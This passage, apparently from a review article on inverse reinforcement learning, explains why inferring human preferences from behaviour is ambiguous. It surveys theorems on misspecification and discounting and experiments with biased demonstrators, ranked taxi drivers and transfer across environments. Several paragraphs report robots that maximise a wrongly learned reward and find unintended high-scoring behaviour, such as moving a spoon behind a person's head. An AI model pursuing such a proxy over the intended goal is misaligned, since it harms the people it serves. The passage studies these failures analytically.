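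This substitution does no harm if the aim is only to imitate the driver and the roads stay the same. It can even help, as it did when Google's separate rewards for individual roads cancelled errors in its map. But it is an error from the start if the aim is to learn the driver's preferences, because the driver never cared about empty crossings.

There is also a mathematical case for a short list of features. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that restricting the set of possible rewards could remove some of the ambiguity, because it may exclude rewards that an algorithm would otherwise confuse. But the restricted set has to contain the true reward, which they say is far from straightforward to ensure. The Stanford researchers could ensure it on their simulated highway because they had written the driving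 instructions themselves. In the pedestrian example, the true reward is outside the set, so no weights on minutes and crossings can express it.

### How much error the standard models can tolerate

A reward is partially identifiable when even unlimited data would narrow it down only to a set of possibilities. One of these is the zero reward, which fits any behaviour. The size of the set depends on the behavioural model, which is the algorithm's assumption about how people turn rewards into actions. In 2023, Skalse and Abate studied the three most common models. They worked out which errors in each model would still leave the learned reward with the same best policies as the true reward, and which would still leave it ranking all policies in the same order.

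| Behavioural model | Assumption about the person | Errors it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Always takes a best action | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Takes better actions more often, but may take any action | For the best policies: any pattern of mistakes in which the best actions are still the most likely and every action has some chance. For the full ranking: only a wrong noise level |
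| Maximum causal entropy, a relative of the taxi method | Trades reward off against keeping choices random | For the full ranking: only a wrong weight on randomness |

The encouraging result for Boltzmann rationality helps to explain why experts make good demonstrators. They can make many kinds of mistake, as long as their most common action in each situation is the right one. The driver with the ringing phone doesn't meet this condition, because she always drives past the turn when her phone rings. An algorithm using this model will therefore infer that she wants to drive past it.

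A little noise in the demonstrator's choices can even help the algorithm infer the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the two noisy models leave less ambiguity than the optimality model when the reward is used in the environment where the algorithm learned it. People confuse similar options more often than very different ones, so someone who usually takes the best route but occasionally takes another shows how close the options are, as well as which is best. If they always took the best route, they would show only which one it was.

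However, none of the three models can tolerate an error in the discount factor or in the assumed effects of actions on the environment. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper shows that, however small the error, the resulting policies are not guaranteed to be similar. In 2023 they had presumed that a small error of either kind would still lead to similar policies.

A driver can go straight home, which is worth 0, or make a detour with two legs. Reward function A gives the first leg −2 and the second leg 0. Reward function B gives them 97 and −100. The table shows the value of the detour for a driver who discounts the second leg by a factor of 0.99 and for one who discounts it by a factor of 0.95.

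| Reward function | Value at 0.99 | Value at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2 + 0.99 × 0 = −2 | −2 + 0.95 × 0 = −2 |
| B | 97 − 0.99 × 100 = −2 | 97 − 0.95 × 100 = +2 |

Suppose the driver's real discount factor is 0.99, and she will behave in exactly the same way whether her reward function is A or B. An algorithm that wrongly assumes 0.95 receives the same data in both cases, so it gives the same answer. But at 0.95, A implies that she should avoid the detour and B implies that she should take it. The algorithm's answer about the detour will therefore be wrong for one of the two reward functions.

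Skalse and Abate measure such errors on a scale from 0 to 1. Two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are usually about 0.5 apart. They proved that with any error in the discount factor, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards. This matters in practice because researchers disagree about how quickly people discount the future, and the disagreement matters more over long horizons. After 100 steps, a factor of 0.99 leaves 37% of a reward's value, while a factor of 0.95 leaves 0.6%.

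An error about the environment can be just as damaging. For example, when a robot on an icy grid tries to move right, it is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Moves to the left work the same way. One reward function gives 1 point for each of the three outcomes on the right. Another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1 point. Each function gives the opposite points for moves to the left. On ice, both functions give the same preference for going right. On dry ground, where the robot moves straight, it would go right under the first function and left under the second. Someone who watched the robot on ice but believed the ground was dry could misjudge where it was trying to go.

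Small errors in the observed behaviour can also matter. A driver who slightly prefers the bridge and one who slightly prefers the tunnel may behave almost identically, so a few misrecorded trips could reverse the inferred preference. A driver with such a weak preference loses little either way, but Skalse and Abate proved that the problem remains even if all reward functions must be the same size, because much of that size can come from parts of the reward that affect no choice.

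### People who change their minds over time

All three standard models assume exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, extended the analysis to people like Alice. Their example is a gym membership. Buying it costs 1 point, exercising at the next step costs 16, and enjoying the benefits at the step after that is worth 30. Using the same discounting rule as for Alice, the full plan is worth

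−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

at the start, so it looks better than going home, which is worth 0. Once the person has bought the membership, however, exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

and going home looks better. Skalse and Abate describe three people who share this reward function. A resolute person keeps to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it. An observer who assumed exponential discounting might decide that the naive person likes owning gym memberships and that the sophisticated person doesn't care about fitness.

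Skalse and Abate show that giving the algorithm the right discounting rule is not enough to work out what the person would do without the inconsistency. For almost any task that ends after a limited number of steps, for every reward function there is another that produces exactly the same behaviour in the person but has different best policies under exponential discounting, so the problem remains even with unlimited data. The only exception is when the person's rule and the exponential rule discount the first step equally, and even then a second theorem shows that the problem arises in some environments.

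This limitation does not affect imitation, since both rewards reproduce what the person does. But a machine that imitates the naive person will also buy the membership and go home. To help the person exercise, it would have to choose between the preferences they have at the front desk and those they have in the changing room. This choice arises under every form of discounting except exponential, which never produces such preference reversals.

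### What can narrow the ambiguity

People infer one another's aims every day and often agree, although they face the same mathematical problem. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity, and hope that a small set of these assumptions would let a machine learn the rest from data. Alice's case supports this hope, because allowing for one well-known bias prevented a badly wrong conclusion. Steinhardt and Evans mention another possible assumption, that we can trust the choices people make after careful thought, expert advice or a trial period. Bob's choice after a month of counselling may be better evidence of his values than his next cigarette. But someone still has to decide what counts as careful thought, and Steinhardt and Evans consider turning the idea into a safe and practical algorithm a challenge.

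Varied environments help most when the demonstrator is nearly optimal. Cao and colleagues showed that combining several environments can reduce the ambiguity, and for a perfectly optimal person, a wide enough range removes all of it except harmless changes of scale. Variation can also expose a missing feature. If the engineers had recorded the driver in both towns, no weights on minutes and crossings would have explained all her routes, and they could have inferred from the poor fit that they should look for another feature. Variation helps less when the demonstrator's errors are unknown, because the observer can explain each new choice as either a preference or a mistake.

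Other kinds of data can supply information that behaviour leaves out. The simplest way to find out whether the driver meant to miss the turn is to ask her. Interpreting her answer also requires assumptions, since she may not know that she was distracted or may prefer not to admit it. But these differ from the assumptions needed to interpret her driving, so each source can help correct errors in the other. Skalse and Abate recommend combining IRL with other data, examining learned rewards before relying on them, and using planning methods that allow for the reward being wrong.

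They also acknowledge that their definition of robustness covers the worst case, so a single pair of troublesome reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, even if the method works for most others. In the detour example, reward function B combined a large prize with an even larger penalty, and few drivers have preferences like that. If the assumed discount factor had been 0.989 instead of 0.95, only a penalty of more than 2,000 points would have reversed the choice. A guarantee that holds with high probability may still be possible when the true reward is likely to be simple and the algorithm considers only simple rewards. The theorems show that accurate inference doesn't follow from the standard assumptions, but not how large the errors usually are for real people with ordinary preferences.

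## Controlled experiments: what happens when the favourable conditions are removed

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors could measure reward recovery on their simulated grid because they had chosen the true rewards themselves. Most of the experiments below use simulated people for the same reason. The researchers write a reward function, program a demonstrator to pursue it with a chosen flaw, and check whether an algorithm can infer the reward from the behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that volunteers would be less useful because researchers would first have to find out what they really wanted. If the researchers misjudged which biases affected the volunteers' answers, they would never discover the mistake.

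### Biased and ill-informed demonstrators

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents an algorithm that allows for false beliefs and temptation. A simulated diner walks around a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two doughnut shops. Like the gym members, the diner may be naive or sophisticated. A naive diner takes the shortest route to the café and gives in to a doughnut shop on the way, while a sophisticated diner takes a longer route to avoid it. The algorithm calculates how well each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and random error explains the walk.

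In one test, the diner ate doughnuts on two trips out of three and reached the café once, by the long route. A model that leaves out temptation infers that the diner prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. The model that includes temptation gave a 59% probability that the diner prefers the café, since someone who liked doughnuts best would have no reason to go out of their way to avoid them. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 27 (54%) agreed, which is too close to an even split to show that most people would read the trips this way.

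The diner was fictional and had no true preferences, so Evans and colleagues could only compare the algorithm's inferences with those of human judges. They called finding a better standard a priority. Their method also requires someone to think of the bias in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether an algorithm could learn the bias from data instead.

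The researchers simulated twelve demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and some misjudged how likely their moves were to go wrong. Half also made random errors. After inferring a reward from 8,000 demonstrations, the researchers planned the best route for that reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward the route earned.

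| Demonstrator | Algorithm assumes optimal choices | Algorithm assumes optimal choices plus noise | Algorithm learns the bias, with some true rewards given | Algorithm learns the bias, starting from optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Short-sighted | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 82.6% |
| Naive about temptation, with random errors | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
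| Overconfident, with random errors | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

On average, learning the bias worked better than assuming a fixed model. But the consistent biases did surprisingly little damage on their own. An algorithm that wrongly assumed optimal choices still earned 83% to 88% of the possible reward when the demonstrator was biased but made no random errors. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because most of the reward in these grids comes from reaching the best square and staying there. As long as the demonstrator eventually gets there, even by an odd route, the algorithm can find the square, but most human aims are harder to locate.

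Learning the bias also lowered the score, because the algorithm had to use a neural network that planned only approximately. With an exact planner and an optimal demonstrator, the score was 98.1% instead of about 87%.

One version learned the bias and the reward together without initially assuming that the demonstrator was nearly optimal. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, more than any other version, but acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the possible total. The version with the exact planner earned 98.1%, although it predicted only 26% of the moves, partly because several moves are often equally good. The first version's results illustrate what Armstrong and Mindermann had proved, that a model can predict behaviour well while inferring a useless reward.

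### When a wrong assumption is worse than none

Chan and colleagues found that assuming the wrong bias did more harm. They used small random tasks with 64 possible reward functions and measured how much probability the algorithm gave to the true one. When it treated a biased person as rational apart from noise, it could do worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour.

Suppose a person who plans only a few steps ahead takes a small prize nearby because a larger one lies beyond those steps. An observer who assumes the person considered both prizes will infer that the person values the small one almost as much as the large one. Seeing more behaviour of this kind will make the observer more confident in this mistaken conclusion.

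The two sets of results are compatible because the researchers scored them differently. Shah and colleagues measured the reward earned, so an error that left the best route unchanged did not lower the score. Chan and colleagues penalised any confidence in a wrong reward, whether or not it would have changed the route. They also found that the observer often did much better once it had identified the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength of that bias wrong.

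A driver's bias can make its reward function easier to infer if the observer knows the bias exactly. In a simulated driving task, a car had to merge into traffic, and its driver had one of four reward functions that put different weights on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and otherwise merged. The observer typically gave the true reward function a probability of 25% for the far-sighted driver, which is no better than chance, and 50% for the short-sighted one (converted from the paper's log loss).

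Short-sighted driving, like slightly random driving, can therefore reveal preferences that expert driving does not. But the observer in this experiment knew how many steps ahead the driver planned. With a real driver, it would have to infer both the preferences and the number of steps from the same behaviour.

### Learning from less successful taxi drivers

Experts can also hide information by avoiding everything bad. If a taxi driver never uses two streets, the record doesn't show which is worse. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, proposed learning from drivers of different skill, by looking for reward weights under which better drivers score higher than worse ones. (Castro wrote the paper in 2011 and posted it almost unchanged eight years after a conference rejected it.)

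The first test of the method used a grid where even rows were better than odd ones, but the expert's route did not show this. With demonstrators of four ranks, the method learned to avoid the odd rows and outperformed Abbeel and Ng's algorithm by at least 20%.

Castro and colleagues then used GPS records from Hangzhou, China. They ranked taxi drivers by the share of the day they spent without a passenger, chose ten drivers for each of three ranks, and learned a weight for each direction of 2,203 road segments. The resulting map gave high values to the airport, bus stations and hospitals, and low values to mountain roads where few people wait for taxis. The map is plausible, but they did not test it on other drivers or check whether following it helped drivers find passengers.

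The ranking also supplied much of the goal. The researchers counted drivers as good if their taxis were rarely empty, which is reasonable if the aim is to find passengers. A driver who turned down fares to collect her children from school would rank as less skilled. Learning human values this way would require a similar ranking of how well people live, and the people making it would first have to settle many questions about values.

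A person's skill can also change while they are being observed. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still learning a task, such as a new driver discovering the back streets. Their results are theoretical. They prove that the observer can infer the learner's preferences for some kinds of learner and some algorithms, and show that no such guarantee is possible for others.

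### Rewards learned from comparisons

The clearest measurements of errors caused by features come from preference comparisons, the method behind the simulated backflip, rather than demonstrations. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used three simulated robot tasks. A computer given the true reward compared pairs of movements, and a neural network learned a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons. The researchers then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward.

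| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad behaviour higher than the good behaviour, so the robots had not simply failed to learn.

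The feeding robot shows how this can happen. Nearly all the training movements brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. On that side, the spoon's distance from the mouth is the same as its position on a front-to-back line, with both at 10 when the spoon is 10 centimetres away and 0 when it reaches the mouth. But when the spoon is 10 centimetres behind the mouth, its distance is still 10 while its position is −10. A reward that favours low positions is therefore higher for moving the spoon behind the person's head than for feeding them. The test comparisons hardly ever included this case, so they could not expose the error, but the robot found it by searching for the highest score.

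Tien and colleagues also changed the features directly. When the reward model in the feeding task could measure everything relevant, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. When they hid the information about the food, success fell to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A robot with the true reward and the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing feature had damaged the learned reward, not the robot's ability to do the task.

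In the scratching task, the network had all the measurements it needed but failed to combine them, even with more data and a larger model. Performance improved sharply once the researchers added a feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch. Abbeel and Ng had similarly given their simulated driver a feature for collisions.

Later work, including *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), calls this kind of error "reward confusion". A related error can occur even when the reward is correct. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always on the right during training, so a program could learn to run right instead of looking for the coin.

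The same confusion could arise with demonstrations, perhaps more easily, because a learner would see even fewer mistakes. A skilled carer, for example, never moves a spoon behind someone's head. But the success rates in the table are for comparisons on three tasks chosen because they cause problems, so they don't show how often IRL would fail.

### Moving the walls

A reward learned from demonstrations can also favour actions that work only in the environment where it was learned. Suppose a goal worth 10 points lies beyond two corridors, and the right-hand one is blocked. The expert turns left. A reward of 10 points for reaching the goal explains this, but so does a 10-point penalty for turning right and no reward for the goal. Under either one, turning left scores 10 points more than turning right. If someone then blocks the left corridor and opens the right one, a robot following the first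 reward reaches the goal, but one following the second still turns left and hits a wall.

The general form of this ambiguity is

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where r is the true reward, s and s′ are the states before and after a move, and Φ is any function that gives each state a number. The added terms cancel over a whole journey, apart from a fixed amount at the start, so r and r′ have the same best policy. They may stop cancelling when the same action starts to lead somewhere else.

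Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by learning the two parts separately and letting the reward depend only on the robot's state, not on its actions. In the corridor example, this rules out a penalty for turning right. They proved that the method finds the true reward, up to a constant, under several conditions, including that the true reward depends only on the state.

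"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes two simulated tests in which conditions changed after training. In the first, the walls of a maze moved. The method consistently reached the goal when its learned reward depended only on states, while versions that could also reward actions favoured the old path, which was now blocked. In the second, a four-legged robot learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With the learned reward, the robot learned to turn around and crawl on its back legs, which nobody had demonstrated. It scored 130, less than half the 316 achieved by training on the true reward, while a copied policy scored −59.

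Basing the reward only on outcomes can worsen results when actions matter in themselves. On an ordinary imitation test with a running robot, the restricted reward scored 892 and an unrestricted one scored 1,840. A reward restricted in this way may also leave out some preferences of people who care how a result comes about, such as someone who would rather lose an election than win it by fraud.

*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) reports another result in IRL's favour. When the researchers moved a robot's goal and the obstacles around it, their hand-tuned cost function led the robot into the obstacles, while the learned one steered it between them. They suggest their method tends to find smaller and better balanced weights.

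### Learning in many settings

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough transfer test in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They generated settings with 20 states and five actions that shared a reward function but differed in where actions led. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations, either in one setting or across ten, and was then tested in 1,000 new ones. The table shows the largest loss of reward in any of the new settings, multiplied by 100. The experiment used two sets of training settings, one in which the settings differed from each other about equally and one in which some were much more alike than others.

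| Method | Settings used for training | Loss, evenly varied | Loss, unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying actions | 1 | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL | 1 | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying, designed for varied settings | 10 | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL, taking the settings in turn | 10 | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, choosing the most informative setting | 10 | 2.86 | 12.63 |

When trained in a single setting, IRL transferred slightly worse than plain copying, although transfer is supposed to be its main advantage. Training in ten evenly varied settings cut its loss by more than 80%. Much of that gain came from the variety, since a copying method trained across settings also did well. When the settings varied unevenly, that copying method did poorly, and IRL did clearly better only when it could choose where to watch the expert.

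In a separate test with 100 mazes, Villin and colleagues found that the algorithm often chose unsolvable ones. With every goal walled off, the expert wandered at random, which showed that it valued all the other squares equally. When the algorithm chose its mazes, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn.

The conditions were favourable in other respects. The expert was optimal apart from a known amount of noise, and the researchers supplied a complete list of features. They could also move walls easily, whereas nobody can change a person's job, health and family ten times to see what she would do in each case.

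Pooling data from many people is an easier way to get variety. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) pooled data from many simulated users of a recommendation service, who had different tastes and grew tired of repeated topics. They then gradually removed each user's favourite genre from the recommendations, which pushed users into situations missing from their own records. Two existing methods lost about 17 percentage points of return for every extra 10% of time in unfamiliar situations, while the pooled method showed no measurable loss.

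The method assumes that everyone's choices combine a small number of shared patterns. This suited the simulation, where the researchers had built the users' tastes from four underlying dimensions. Tran and colleagues also considered using a driving simulator for this test, but ordinary driving there already revealed the features that mattered, so plausible changes did not create a clear enough gap. That may be one reason IRL has worked so well in driving.

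*ConTraIRL* (2026) sets a harder problem by changing both the goal and the effects of actions, then testing rewards on combinations absent from training.

### How large the errors are

According to the theorems, a small mistake in the assumptions can produce a badly wrong reward, but a badly wrong reward does not always do much harm. In the merging task, Chan and colleagues used a second algorithm that estimates the reward weights directly. For the far-sighted driver, the similarity between the learned and true weights was only 0.35, on a scale where 1 means the same proportions and 0 means no relation. A car that planned with the learned weights still earned a normalised reward of 0.86. For the most short-sighted driver, the similarity was 0.999, but the reward was only 0.08 higher, at 0.94.

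The robot arms had the opposite problem. With a reward that was correct on 97% of new comparisons, they reached the target in only 10% of attempts. The size of a reward's error is therefore a poor guide to the damage it will do. That damage depends more on whether the machine stays in situations like those in its data, and a machine that searches hard for high scores is likely to leave those situations.

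None of these experiments measures the error for real people pursuing their own aims over months or years. Participants in Evans and colleagues' study judged a fictional diner. The Hangzhou study used real drivers, but the researchers had only weekday data from one month and no independent record of what the drivers wanted. Tran and colleagues write that validation on real behavioural data "remains open".

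Some values may never appear in such data. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom, a preference he has never had occasion to show. Pooled records might show how people who did find one reacted. They would not help with a new technology or an unprecedented disaster, because nobody has yet faced those choices.
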